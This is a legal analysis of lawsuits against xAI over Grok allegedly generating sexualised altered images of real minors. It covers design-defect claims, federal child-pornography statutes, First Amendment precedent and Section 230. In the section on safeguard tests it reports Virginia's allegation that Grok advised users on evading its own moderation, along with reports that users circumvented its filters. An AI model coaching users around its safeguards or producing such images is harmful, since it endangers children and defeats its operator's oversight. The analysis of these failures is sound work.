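The plaintiffs have plenty of evidence that xAI wanted Grok to make sexual content. When it launched the chatbot in November 2023, xAI promised answers to "spicy questions" that other AI systems reject. An employee posted in July 2025 that Grok Imagine had a spicy mode that "can do nudity". In August, Musk compared the feature to the contest between the videotape formats VHS and Betamax, apparently referring to the wider choice of pornography on VHS. xAI advertised Spicy Mode as a benefit of its paid subscriptions until shortly before the January suit.

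Wanting to sell lawful adult content is different from wanting to sell CSAM. The plaintiffs need evidence connecting the two, and their lawyers plead much of that connection on information and belief. They allege that Musk and others at xAI must have known that a model able to make lawful adult content could also make CSAM.

The plaintiffs' best document is a system prompt that xAI published on 6 November 2025. In it, xAI told Grok 4 to "assume good intent" and that "teenage" or "girl" does not necessarily imply that someone is underage. An innocent explanation is that many people call adult women girls, and a chatbot that ignored this would refuse harmless requests. But for an image generator, the instruction favors treating someone of uncertain age as an adult, which is the more dangerous assumption.

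xAI also published a separate safety prompt that told Grok to avoid creating or distributing CSAM, including fictional depictions. This helps xAI, because it shows that the company did not invite such images. It also helps the plaintiffs, because a company that writes a rule against something has foreseen it.

The two prompts may have had little to do with the Tennessee images. The lawyers do not show that xAI's image generator received them when a request came from another company's app. The passage about teenagers is also about how to interpret words, but the suspect allegedly supplied photographs.

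There were earlier warnings. The January *Class Action Complaint* says that a senior employee wrote on 24 July 2025, days before Grok Imagine's release, that xAI "urgently" needed people for its safety team. When an X user expressed surprise that xAI worked on safety, the employee replied that he was "working on it". In August, the distinction between real and imaginary people failed in the case of an adult, when a reporter using the new spicy mode received topless videos of a famous singer without asking for nudity.

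The Consumer Federation of America's *Spicy Grok Request for Investigation Consumer Coalition* (2025) is a mid-August letter about Spicy Mode from fifteen organisations to government enforcement offices. It was not addressed to xAI, so the plaintiffs would need to show that the company knew of it. The plaintiffs' lawyers also cite a September 2025 Business Insider article about workers who reviewed explicit material for Grok. Any reports from those workers about attempts to make CSAM could be better evidence of what xAI knew than any of Musk's posts.

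### The scandal on X and what xAI changed

The best-known evidence against xAI is the wave of altered pictures that appeared on X when users asked Grok to undress people in other users' photographs. Most of these pictures came after the Tennessee images.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Musk announces that X Premium subscribers can use Grok Imagine |
| 20 October | A press release formally announces Spicy Mode |
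| 6 November | xAI publishes the Grok 4 system prompt |
| 6 December | Jane Doe 1 sees her files |
| 24 December | xAI opens Grok's image editing on X to all users |
| Late December | Police arrest the suspect |
| 28 December | Grok's account on X posts an altered picture of real girls, whose ages it later gives as between 12 and 16 |
| 31 December | Musk asks Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini, and similar requests about other people multiply |
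| 1 January 2026 | An xAI employee replies to a user who has raised the problem of altered pictures of children |
| 2 January | Musk jokes about the trend: "Poor Grok" |
| 8 January | xAI limits Grok's image features on X to paying subscribers |
| 14–15 January | xAI announces limits on pictures of real people in revealing clothing |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue |

For the Tennessee plaintiffs, the later events are mainly evidence of what the model could do. A model that produced images undressing real people in late December could probably have done so a few weeks earlier. The posts from Grok's account that the lawyers call acknowledgements deserve less weight, because the chatbot generates apologies the same way it generates other text and could have posted them without any employee investigating first.

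The trend on X also mostly involved revealing clothing, while the plaintiffs allege complete nudity. A researcher's review in January is closer to their case. Of 800 archived links to pictures and videos from Grok Imagine, slightly under 10% appeared to contain CSAM, some of it photorealistic. The links were not a random sample of what people made with Grok, and the lawyers do not say how many of the files started from a photograph of a real child. Still, the finding suggests that any protections in place at the time were failing.

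Musk's public reaction helps the plaintiffs portray xAI as indifferent. He laughed at the altered pictures and praised X's user growth during the trend, according to Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026). Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* reports that 35 state attorneys general took a similar view of the company in 2026, writing that it had built some of this behaviour into Grok as "a feature, not a bug".

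xAI's first change was to restrict Grok's image features on X to subscribers. The plaintiffs' lawyers say that this merely ensured that xAI would profit from the images. That is a little unfair, since people who pay usually leave billing details and may behave more cautiously. But subscribers could still make the pictures, and xAI must have known that they could.

In mid-January, X's safety team announced that the Grok account on X could no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. xAI also blocked users from generating such pictures "where it's illegal", according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). The lawyers in the January suit describe the change as regional limits that had no effect in the United States. The North Carolina Department of Justice said at the time that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the number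 of sexualised images, but it wanted proof that they worked.

Later tests found that Grok's safeguards did not fully work. In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised pictures of people even when users warned that the subjects had not consented. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued in November, and the state alleges that Grok advised users on getting around its own moderation. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia also alleges people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website.

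These tests provide little direct evidence about CSAM, because nobody can lawfully test for it by asking Grok to generate it. But they suggest that xAI has struggled to enforce its rule about real people, the rule that would have mattered most to the Tennessee plaintiffs.

xAI, which took the name SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, answered the states with a long statement on 23 November. It blamed users, who it said had deliberately broken its terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Silverman quotes it as saying that it "acted promptly" when people found ways to misuse Grok Imagine "earlier this year", and that it now screens every prompt and checks every output. xAI has taken the same position in court by suing a user, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reported.

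The statement does not rebut the Tennessee allegations. The suspect allegedly made his files in 2025, but xAI's account of responding promptly concerns 2026. The statement also describes xAI's classifiers in the present tense, which leaves unclear whether Grok had them in the autumn of 2025. If Grok already had both kinds by then, the plaintiffs will find it hard to prove that xAI left out the standard safeguards, and will have to argue that it built them badly. If xAI added them later, it will have to explain the delay.

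### Whether Grok is a product

Strict liability applies only to products. Courts developed the doctrine for physical goods such as cars and power tools, and they disagree about how far it applies to software.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply strict liability to a mushroom guide whose readers had been poisoned. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might be. xAI could compare Grok's pictures to the book's contents. The plaintiffs would reply that they object to missing filters rather than to an idea.

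More recent judges have often separated the two in this way. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal district now hearing the Tennessee case, let many claims against social media companies go ahead. Law & Crime's *TikTok, Snapchat, Meta must face major class action lawsuit* lists alleged defects including poor age verification, weak parental controls and filters that alter a person's appearance. She dismissed some claims about algorithms and notifications. Her ruling is less useful to the plaintiffs than it looks, because the main claims in *ECF 430 Order granting and denying in part* arose under the laws of New York, Georgia and Oregon.

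A month earlier, California state judge Carolyn Kuhl had ruled differently in parallel cases, rejecting the product liability claims against the social media companies but allowing an ordinary negligence claim to continue.

The closest AI ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager who died after conversations with a chatbot. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the chats. She let nearly all of the claims proceed, which the Center for Humane Technology celebrated in *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. The ruling came before any trial and does not bind a California court.

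The Tennessee plaintiffs' lawyers describe Grok as a product that xAI distributes through Apple's and Google's app stores and by subscription. That description is harder to apply here because the suspect allegedly used another company's app. If that app sent requests to xAI's servers, its maker never received the software and was buying something that looks more like a service. The lawyers could call the image model a component of the app, but they would then need to show that the defect was in the model and not in settings the app's maker may have chosen or instructions it may have added.

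Jane Does 4 and 5 avoid this problem because their claims concern Grok itself.

### California's two tests of a design defect

If California law governs and Grok is a product, the plaintiffs can prove a defect in either of the two ways the state's supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). They do not need to have been customers, because California has allowed injured bystanders to sue manufacturers since 1969.

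Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The plaintiffs have an intuitive argument because almost anyone would expect a mainstream image app to refuse to turn a schoolgirl's yearbook photograph into CSAM. xAI promoted "spicy" content, but consumers would still expect that refusal, since its policies prohibited the sexual exploitation of children.

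However, the California Supreme Court limited this test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to cases where everyday experience tells jurors how safe a product should be. Jurors know that a car should not explode while waiting at a traffic light, but they need experts to tell them how well its frame should survive a complicated collision.

Whether this case is closer to the traffic light depends on what the suspect did. If he uploaded a photograph and made a plain request, jurors would not need to understand image classifiers to conclude that Grok should have refused. If he spent hours defeating safeguards, they would have to decide how well a reasonable system withstands a determined user, and ordinary people have no settled expectations about that. The lawyers allege that users used Grok "as intended", while Musk has blamed "adversarial hacking" for unexpected results. No public evidence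 shows which description fits the suspect.

The risk-benefit test suits the case better. The plaintiffs have to show that the design caused their injuries. xAI must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which is an unusual advantage for a plaintiff. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what consumers would have lost with it.

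The danger was serious, and xAI can't easily call it unlikely after writing a rule against it. To show that a safer design was feasible, the plaintiffs can point to competitors that prohibited sexual images and to xAI's statements about refusing explicit pictures of real people.

xAI's January 2026 changes look like the perfect evidence that a safer design was possible, but the plaintiffs may not be able to use them freely. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars evidence of later safety measures as proof of a defect or of negligence, because lawmakers did not want to discourage companies from fixing things. A judge can still admit such evidence if xAI disputes that a safer design was feasible. That gives xAI's lawyers a reason to concede the point and argue about costs.

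How much users would lose depends on which alternative design the plaintiffs propose. Banning all sexual content would take away a lawful product that many adults evidently wanted. Refusing to sexualise uploaded photographs would take away much less, though some adults might want sexual pictures of themselves, and a cautious filter would wrongly refuse some harmless edits, such as those to fashion photographs. A jury seems unlikely to decide that those losses outweigh the risk to children. If the plaintiffs can prove that Grok made the images and that it counts as a product, this narrower alternative probably gives them their most promising design claim.

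Under both tests, the plaintiffs face another obstacle because California courts usually reserve strict product liability for physical injury and property damage. The plaintiffs mainly allege anxiety, depression and damage to their reputations. Their allegations of sleeplessness, trouble eating and a need for medical help may come closer to physical injury, but xAI will probably argue that strict liability does not cover their injuries.

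### Whether the suspect's crime protects xAI

xAI's most natural defence is that the suspect is responsible. He allegedly chose the photographs, asked for the images and traded them. In law, a later act by someone else can be a "superseding cause", which relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

In California, a product's designer can remain liable even if someone else's crime caused the injury, as long as the crime was a foreseeable danger of the design. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), a teenager threw a piece of concrete from an overpass through a truck's windshield, badly injuring the driver. The driver's side argued that the windshield was defective. A state appeals court ordered a new trial because the first jury had received wrong instructions about the teenager's crime. A truck's designer can foresee that objects will hit the windshield, even if it can't predict who will throw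 one.

The plaintiffs' case for foreseeability is at least as good. People had used AI to make fake nude images of classmates for years before Grok Imagine existed, and xAI had named the crime in its safety prompt. So the suspect's guilt alone is unlikely to shield xAI from liability.

The plaintiffs still have to show that the particular defect contributed to their injuries. Evidence about advertising may not help much, because nothing public suggests that the suspect saw xAI's promotion of Spicy Mode. xAI could also argue that he would have used a different generator if Grok had refused. The plaintiffs would reply that xAI is liable for the images it made, and that even a small obstacle might have discouraged a teenager's acquaintance using a phone app. Their lawyers' July allegation about Stability AI makes xAI's argument more plausible, because it is a reminder that other models were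 available.

### The negligence and emotional-distress claims

The plaintiffs also plead the design claim as negligence. This version concerns xAI's behaviour rather than the product, so they have to prove that a reasonable company would have acted differently. The burden of proof stays with them, whereas under the risk-benefit test it shifts to xAI. But the claim could survive a ruling that Grok is not a product, as negligence claims did in the state social media cases. Competitors' conduct matters more in negligence, though it isn't conclusive, because a whole industry can be careless.

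xAI may respond that it had no duty to protect strangers from a criminal. California law generally imposes such a duty only when the defendant has a special relationship with one of the people involved, or has itself created the danger. The plaintiffs would rely on the second exception. They say that xAI's own model made each image on xAI's own servers, which is more than failing to stop somebody else. This is a strong reply if the March theory is correct. It would be much weaker if xAI's model had no part in the Tennessee images.

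The claim for negligent undertaking is less convincing. It usually applies to someone who takes on a protective task and does it badly, such as a company that agrees to inspect another firm's machinery and overlooks a fault. The plaintiffs must show that the carelessness increased the danger, or that somebody relied on the protection. But the lawyers mostly describe safety measures that xAI *should* have adopted. They could argue that xAI took on a protective task when it banned CSAM in the system prompt. An ineffective ban doesn't obviously leave children in more danger than no ban, though, and the lawyers don't explain how the plaintiffs relied on it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with their assertion that xAI used no standard safeguards.

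In California, negligent infliction of emotional distress is a negligence claim in which the injury is emotional, not a separate wrong. Courts restrict it because almost any careless act can upset someone. The plaintiffs, who had no relationship with xAI, call themselves "direct victims", a category that usually requires a duty arising from a relationship with the defendant or from something the defendant had agreed to do. Their lawyers argue that xAI owed them a duty as the foreseeable subjects of the images, and that it had received direct reports about altered pictures of real minors. The reports they identify came around New Year, after Jane Doe 1 had seen her files.

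The claim for *intentional* infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct, with either intent to cause severe distress or reckless disregard of that risk. A jury might well find it outrageous to promote sexual image generation while ignoring an obvious danger to children. But California courts generally require the defendant to have directed the conduct at the plaintiff, or to have acted recklessly towards a plaintiff it knew was present. xAI did not know these three teenagers existed, so the plaintiffs would have to persuade the court that it is enough for xAI to have known that children in general would be harmed.

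## Whether a company can produce, distribute or possess the images through its model

In their first three claims, the plaintiffs go further than in the design claims and accuse xAI itself of committing federal child pornography crimes. Masha's Law does not require a conviction or even a prosecution, but the plaintiffs have to prove every element of each crime. The hardest element to prove will probably be that xAI acted knowingly.

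All three crimes come from one section, § 2252A, of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

- Count 1 uses subsection (a)(7), which applies to anyone who "knowingly produces with intent to distribute, or distributes" an altered depiction of an identifiable minor. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison.
- Count 2 uses subsection (a)(2), on knowingly distributing child pornography. A first offence carries 5 to 20 years.
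- Count 3 uses subsection (a)(5)(B), on knowingly possessing it. A first offence usually carries up to 10 years.

Each crime also needs a link to interstate or foreign commerce, which is rarely hard to show for anything sent over the internet.

Masha's Law covers only people who were victims "while a minor". xAI could use this against anyone whose childhood photograph a user altered after she turned 18. The lawyers write that Jane Doe 1 was a minor "during the operative time". They also cite § 2252A(f), which lets "any person aggrieved" by these crimes sue, whatever their age.

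### The federal definitions

Under § 2256, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* reproduces, an image has to show "sexually explicit conduct" to be child pornography. It must also fit at least one of three descriptions:

- Its production involved a minor engaging in that conduct. This covers photographs and videos of actual abuse.
- It is a digital or computer-generated image that looks to an ordinary viewer like an actual minor engaging in that conduct. This covers photorealistic pictures of children who do not exist.
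- Someone created, adapted or modified it so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in that conduct. This covers morphed images.

The plaintiffs rely on the last description. An "identifiable minor" must meet the condition about age, which Jane Doe 1 can do through her older photographs, and must be recognisable as an actual person by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature. The definition does not require proof of who the person is. The files allegedly kept the plaintiffs' faces, so they should easily meet the requirement to be recognisable.

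It also does not matter that the body in the picture is not a real person's. People accused of distributing or possessing child pornography can sometimes defend themselves by showing that no actual minor was used to make it, but Congress excluded morphed images from that defence.

### Morphed images and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits how broad these definitions can be. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban the distribution of child pornography even when it is not legally obscene. The justices reasoned that making it harms children, that its circulation prolongs the harm, and that sales encourage more abuse. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court also let states ban possessing it at home.

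Those reasons are weaker when no child was involved. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show minors. It did not rule on the ban on morphed images, but it noted that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the material in *Ferber*.

Most appeals courts that have answered the question since then have found morphed images unprotected, including the federal appeals court in New York in *United States v. Hotaling* (2011). The trial judge in that case, Mordue (2008), described a charge of possessing morphed images under the provision that the plaintiffs use for Count 3.

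The closest precedent for the Tennessee suit is the Sixth Circuit's *Jane Doe, et al v. Dean Boland*, a 2012 civil decision. Boland, a lawyer and technology expert, altered pictures of two children from a stock photography website so that the children appeared to be engaged in sex acts. He used the images to help people accused of child pornography crimes argue that they might not have known what they were viewing. The children's parents sued under Masha's Law and § 2252A(f), according to Justia's *Doe v. Boland, No. 11-4237 (6th Cir. 2012)* (2012), and the appeals court upheld a $300,000 award.

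*United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr* (Gregg Costa, 2020) gives the fullest account of the disagreement between the courts. The defendant had put his grandchildren's faces on adults' bodies. Citing a 2010 Supreme Court decision about videos of animal cruelty, he argued that child pornography loses its protection only when it records the abuse of a real child. Judge Costa replied that one paragraph in a case about animals could not overrule decisions that had relied partly on the harm to children's reputations and emotional well-being. That reasoning fits the Tennessee plaintiffs, who fear that classmates and college admissions officers will think the pictures are real.

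In 2014, the federal appeals court in St. Louis accepted a version of the losing argument, holding that a morphed image made from an adult's body is protected speech. It still upheld the conviction of a man who had sent one to a child's Facebook page. According to Justia's *United States v. Anderson, No. 13-2337 (8th Cir. 2014)* (2014), the court found that the government had a compelling interest in protecting the child and no less restrictive way to do so. Even under this approach, the plaintiffs could probably defend their distribution claim, though their possession claim would be less secure.

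The plaintiffs' lawyers cite *Shoemaker v. Taylor* (2013), but the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind the San Jose judge, avoided the question in that case. It held only that the Supreme Court had not clearly established a right to morphed images.

Recent rulings about AI have mostly concerned invented children. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the most important one, which the federal appeals court in Chicago issued in August 2026. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg used Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make obscene pictures of invented children. The court held that he could not be prosecuted for possessing them at home, because the Supreme Court had protected private possession of obscenity in 1969 and had rejected the government's other arguments in *Free Speech Coalition*. Two of the three judges said they would welcome new guidance from the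 Supreme Court.

Other courts have been less protective. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a 2025 case about anime pictures, the St. Louis court held that obscene images of minors are unprotected whether the children are real or fictional. According to the Justice Department, a court also rejected an Ohio man's First Amendment challenge to charges of receiving and possessing obscene AI images.

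This dispute is unlikely to help xAI. The plaintiffs are real people, and the Chicago judges noted that the Supreme Court had set morphed images apart. The Court of Special Appeals of Maryland (2025) similarly read a state law on possession to cover altered pictures of real children but not pictures that involve no real child. Anderegg also won only on possession at home, and he still faces charges of producing and distributing the images. A company running commercial servers can hardly claim the privacy of a home.

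### When a nude image is a "lascivious exhibition"

A picture of a minor is child pornography under the statute only if it shows sexually explicit conduct, so nudity alone, as in a photograph of a baby in the bath, is not enough. The statute lists several kinds of such conduct, and the plaintiffs rely on the "lascivious exhibition of the anus, genitals, or pubic area", which may be real or simulated. That phrase does not cover breasts, which probably explains why the lawyers leave a topless picture of Jane Doe 1 out of the files they call CSAM.

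To decide whether an exhibition is lascivious, courts often use six factors from *United States v. Dost*, a 1986 decision by a federal trial judge in California. No single factor is decisive, and an image does not need to meet them all.

| *Dost* factor | What the March filing alleges |
|---|---|
| The picture focuses on the genitals or pubic area | No such focus; the lawyers describe pictures of the whole body |
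| The setting is sexually suggestive | Ordinary places, such as a public beach |
| The pose is unnatural, or the clothing inappropriate for the child's age | An unnatural pose for all three plaintiffs |
| The child is fully or partly nude | Full nudity |
| The picture suggests coyness or sexual willingness | "Sexually suggestive" content, without details |
| Someone designed the picture to arouse the viewer | Arousal as the only purpose of the alteration |

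The plaintiffs' best argument is about purpose, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for digitally removing a schoolgirl's clothes. When the Ninth Circuit upheld the *Dost* convictions in 1987, it reasoned that lasciviousness is a characteristic of the exhibition the photographer arranges, not of the child. Appeals courts have also upheld convictions of people who secretly filmed children undressing, even though the children were behaving normally.

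xAI's lawyers could respond that the allegations look formulaic. The *Class Action Complaint* makes nearly the same statement about the pose for each plaintiff. For Jane Does 2 and 3, it reports only that police described pictures without clothes, and does not explain how the lawyers know about the poses. They may never have seen the files, which would be illegal for them to keep.

xAI could also cite a Masha's Law case about the cover of Nirvana's album *Nevermind*, which shows a naked baby swimming. In September 2025 a federal judge in Los Angeles ruled against the man who had been that baby, because no reasonable jury could find the picture sexually explicit. Another possible source of support is the federal appeals court in Washington, which rejected the *Dost* factors in 2022 in favour of a narrower reading of the statute.

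But the album cover was an ordinary picture of a baby, whereas the suspect allegedly altered these photographs for sexual use and traded them for sexual material. Juries generally decide such questions. In August 2025, for instance, an appeals court considered a jury's finding that pictures on a man's phone were child pornography (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2025). The fully nude images will probably get the plaintiffs past this question at the start of the case.

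It is less clear whether bikini pictures are child pornography. Congress declared in 1994 that an exhibition need not be nude, so a picture of a clothed child can qualify if someone composed it in a lascivious way. But a picture that replaces a girl's clothes with a bikini and leaves her in an ordinary pose meets few of the *Dost* factors. It may be cruel and illegal under other laws without being child pornography. Some pictures that users made with Grok on X showed transparent clothing or sexual poses, and those might qualify.

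The lawyers cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that in 11 days around New Year Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images on X that appeared to show children. It is not known how many of those would meet the federal definition. The lawyers' proposed class covers "sexualized" images in general, so it is also unclear how many of the images it covers would meet that definition.

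### Who produces the image

If an image that Grok made at a user's request is child pornography, Count 1 depends on whether xAI "produced" it.

The statute defines "producing" broadly, to include directing, manufacturing, issuing, publishing and advertising. "Directing" describes the user's role well, but "manufacturing" fairly describes what xAI's servers did. More than one person can produce the same image, so the plaintiffs do not need to show that the suspect was uninvolved.

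xAI will probably compare itself to the maker of a camera or of photo-editing software. That comparison is poor if the model ran on xAI's servers. A camera company does not take part in each photograph, while xAI would have received every order, carried it out and returned the result. It would be closer to a photography studio, although one with no photographer.

xAI has a better argument from copyright law, where judges have had to decide who makes a copy when a customer uses a company's automated system. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court held that customers, not their cable company, made the copies when they used a remote video recorder to save a programme. The Ninth Circuit similarly does not hold a company directly responsible for copying just because its system made the copy automatically. xAI could argue that only the suspect decided to make these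 images.

The plaintiffs can answer that a video recorder saves a programme that already exists. Grok generated most of what made the pictures illegal, including the body, and xAI chose what to train the model on and which requests it would refuse. That seems enough to call xAI a producer in the ordinary sense of the word, although no appeals court appears to have applied the statute to a company this way.

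The lawyers might also rely on the word "advertising" in the definition, since xAI promoted Spicy Mode. This would be a weak argument, because the statute concerns advertising child pornography, while xAI advertised a feature that could make sexual pictures.

Count 1 also requires the plaintiffs to prove either distribution or an intent to distribute. xAI presumably intended its system to deliver each picture to whoever requested it. The plaintiffs do not have to show that xAI wanted the suspect to trade the files on Telegram.

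### Distribution and possession on a server

Returning an image to the person who requested it is probably distribution. The word usually means transferring something to someone else, and one recipient is enough. If the third-party app used xAI's model, xAI would have sent the image to the app's maker or its customer, and either transfer should count.

Automation alone is not a defence. In *United States v. Shaffer* (2007), a man had left child pornography in a shared folder that strangers could download from. A federal appeals court compared him to the owner of a self-service petrol station, who distributes petrol even though the customers pump it. The Ninth Circuit adopted the same approach to shared folders in 2012. But the defendants in both cases knew what was in their folders, and the plaintiffs suing xAI have not shown that anyone there knew about the images in their case.

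Possession is harder to establish. The plaintiffs allege that xAI held the finished files on its servers before sending them. Since 2008, the definition of a visual depiction has included transmitted image data, "whether or not stored in a permanent format". xAI therefore could not defeat the possession claim merely by showing that a file existed for only a few seconds.

Possession also requires knowledge and control. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit held that a man did not possess pictures his web browser had automatically saved in a hidden folder if he did not know about the files and could not control them. xAI controls its own servers, which helps the plaintiffs, but an automatic copy that no employee knew about would still resemble the browser's saved files.

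An image model generates pictures from its parameters, not from stored images, so the possession claim depends on the finished files and any copies xAI kept. The lawyers confuse this point by writing that Grok generated the pictures "using image databases on its servers".

A limited defence covers someone who possesses fewer than three images, promptly destroys or reports them, and lets no one except law enforcement see them. It would be little use to xAI even for a single file, because xAI's system would already have sent the file to a customer.

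### What xAI had to know

All three crimes require the defendant to have acted "knowingly". In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the same word in § 2252, a neighbouring statute with similar wording, requires defendants to know both that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor. The Court warned that otherwise a druggist who returned an uninspected roll of developed film to a customer could be guilty of distributing child pornography.

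The druggist example is awkward for the plaintiffs because Grok's system also returned pictures to customers without anyone inspecting them. Unlike the druggist, Grok allegedly created the illegal content, but this mainly helps the plaintiffs show production. It does not show that anyone at xAI knew what a particular picture contained.

The lawyers' allegations about knowledge are mostly general. They say Musk and other decision makers knew that Grok could make CSAM and that sexual content would be created on xAI's servers. In one place they go further and say xAI knew Grok "was being used" to produce CSAM. But almost all of their specific examples date from after Jane Doe 1 saw her files. One earlier warning, from July 2025, was about an animated chatbot companion's conversation, not altered photographs. The lawyers do not allege that any employee saw the plaintiffs' images or that any software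 flagged them.

The plaintiffs can make a reasonable case that general knowledge should be enough, because a person who is practically certain that something will happen is often said to know it. The estimate for the wave on X implies that about one image in 200 (23,000 out of 4.6 million) was a sexualised picture that appeared to show a child. A company with figures like that could hardly doubt that its next million images would include some like these, even if it could not say which ones.

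They can also argue that an employee who altered a girl's yearbook photograph by hand would see her face and know what the result was. If xAI is right that replacing that employee with software removes the knowledge, a company could produce illegal images in huge numbers and be safe from these claims because nobody looked. Congress can hardly have wanted that when it extended the law to computer-made images.

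The doctrine of wilful blindness offers a partial answer. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, people are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Courts can then treat them as if they knew it. The plaintiffs could cite the instruction that "teenage" does not necessarily mean underage, and the safeguards they say xAI left out.

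xAI has a strong reply. Failing to check is usually careless, and wilful blindness requires a deliberate effort not to find out. xAI had also told Grok to avoid CSAM, which is an odd thing for a company to do if it is trying not to notice the problem. The plaintiffs would need evidence of a choice to stay ignorant, such as a manager refusing to install a classifier because of what it might reveal.

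xAI can also argue that practical certainty proves too much. A large photo laboratory, email provider or cloud storage company can be practically certain that some customers' files are illegal. If that were knowledge, these companies would be committing serious crimes every day. Federal law requires online services to report CSAM they know about, but does not require them to search for it, and that choice would make little sense if general awareness already made them criminals. Courts in other fields have been wary of general knowledge too. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), for instance, an appeals court held that eBay was not liable for counterfeit jewellery just because it knew that some sellers were offering it.

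The criminal penalties make this argument stronger. The statute's words must have the same meaning in a civil suit as in a prosecution, and courts resolve serious doubts about what a criminal statute means in the defendant's favour. A judge who accepted the plaintiffs' reading would also have to accept that xAI's executives might face at least five years in prison for distribution because they knew their product could be misused.

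According to the ABA Journal's *6th Circuit*, Judge Jeffrey Sutton accepted that Boland had meant to help criminal defendants and not to harm the children, but upheld the award anyway. A defendant without a bad motive can therefore still be liable. But *Boland* does not settle whether a company can produce, distribute or possess the images through its model, because Boland chose and altered the photographs himself and knew exactly what he had made.

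xAI therefore has the better argument on the facts alleged in March. Even at the start of the case, a judge does not have to accept a bare statement that xAI acted "knowingly", and could dismiss these counts and let the plaintiffs try again with more detail.

Evidence about the particular files could change that. Suppose xAI's software had labelled one of the pictures as a probable sexual image of a minor and the system had delivered it anyway. xAI could argue that a computer's label is not human knowledge, and it is unclear how a court would respond. But if employees had received such warnings, or had set the system to ignore them, the plaintiffs would have a much stronger case. A user's report of a particular image would also help the plaintiffs if xAI kept or distributed the image after receiving the report.

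A company that monitors its output carefully is more likely to acquire the knowledge that makes it liable, which gives it an incentive to monitor less. But a company that finds such an image can block it before delivery and report it, which weakens that incentive. The company is at legal risk if it detects the images and continues to send them.

### When the model runs on someone else's computer

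The three claims are much weaker against Stability AI if the app's maker downloaded one of its models, because Stability AI would not have made, sent or stored the picture, or had any way to learn about a particular child.

The plaintiffs' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser confirmed in a July announcement that the suit includes claims under Masha's Law and a proposed class against Stability AI. The announcement does not explain how Stability AI is supposed to have committed the underlying crimes. The plaintiffs might argue that it "manufactured" the images by building the model. That would stretch the word's meaning a long way, because the model can also make many lawful images and produced these only when someone supplied the photographs.

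The definition of a visual depiction includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", so the plaintiffs might also argue that the model's parameters are one. But the parameters cannot be converted into a picture of one of these plaintiffs without her photograph. The CSAM alleged to have been in Stability AI's training data does not help them either. Possessing it could be a crime against the children it showed, but no one alleges that the plaintiffs were among those children.

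The *Anderegg* prosecution shows that a model's developer can be far removed from the images a user makes with it. The government alleges that Anderegg installed Stable Diffusion himself and added software that let it make more explicit pictures. On those facts, Anderegg would have produced and possessed the images, not the developer.

The plaintiffs could instead accuse Stability AI of helping the app's maker or the suspect commit a crime. They would generally have to show that the company intended the crime to succeed, and knowing that strangers may misuse a product is rarely enough. It is also unclear whether Masha's Law lets victims sue those who help. The allegation that Stability AI loosened its safeguards to win back users fits a claim of careless design much better.

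If the app's maker ran the model, all three counts would apply more naturally to it, because its own computers would have made the picture and delivered it to the suspect. If it advertised the app for undressing people, it could hardly deny knowing that the results were sexual, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove that it knew some of the people were minors.

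## Whether Section 230 protects the companies, and the trafficking exception

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, could defeat many of the plaintiffs' claims before anyone finds out what xAI knew. It bars many suits that treat an online service as the publisher of someone else's content. For example, the plaintiffs would struggle to hold Discord liable for hosting the files that the suspect allegedly uploaded there.

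xAI's position is less clear because, on the plaintiffs' account, nobody uploaded sexual images to it. Its model made them. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, raised the issue the day after the suit began.

### What the law protects

The key provision, § 230(c)(1), says that a provider of an "interactive computer service" may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that another "information content provider" supplied. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit turned this into a three-part test. A defendant is immune if:

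- it provides or uses an interactive computer service, which roughly means a system that lets many people reach a server;
- the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker; and
- someone else provided the information in question.

The defendant has to show that it meets all three conditions. A San Jose judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California restated that rule in the *Order Granting Defendants’ Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*, a ruling in favour of TikTok and YouTube.

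*Barnes* refers to claims under state law, but courts apply Section 230 to federal claims too. This matters for Counts 1 to 3, which rest on federal child pornography crimes. Section 230 has an exception for enforcing those criminal statutes, but courts have generally read it to cover only prosecutions, so xAI could still raise Section 230 as a defense when victims sue over the same crimes.

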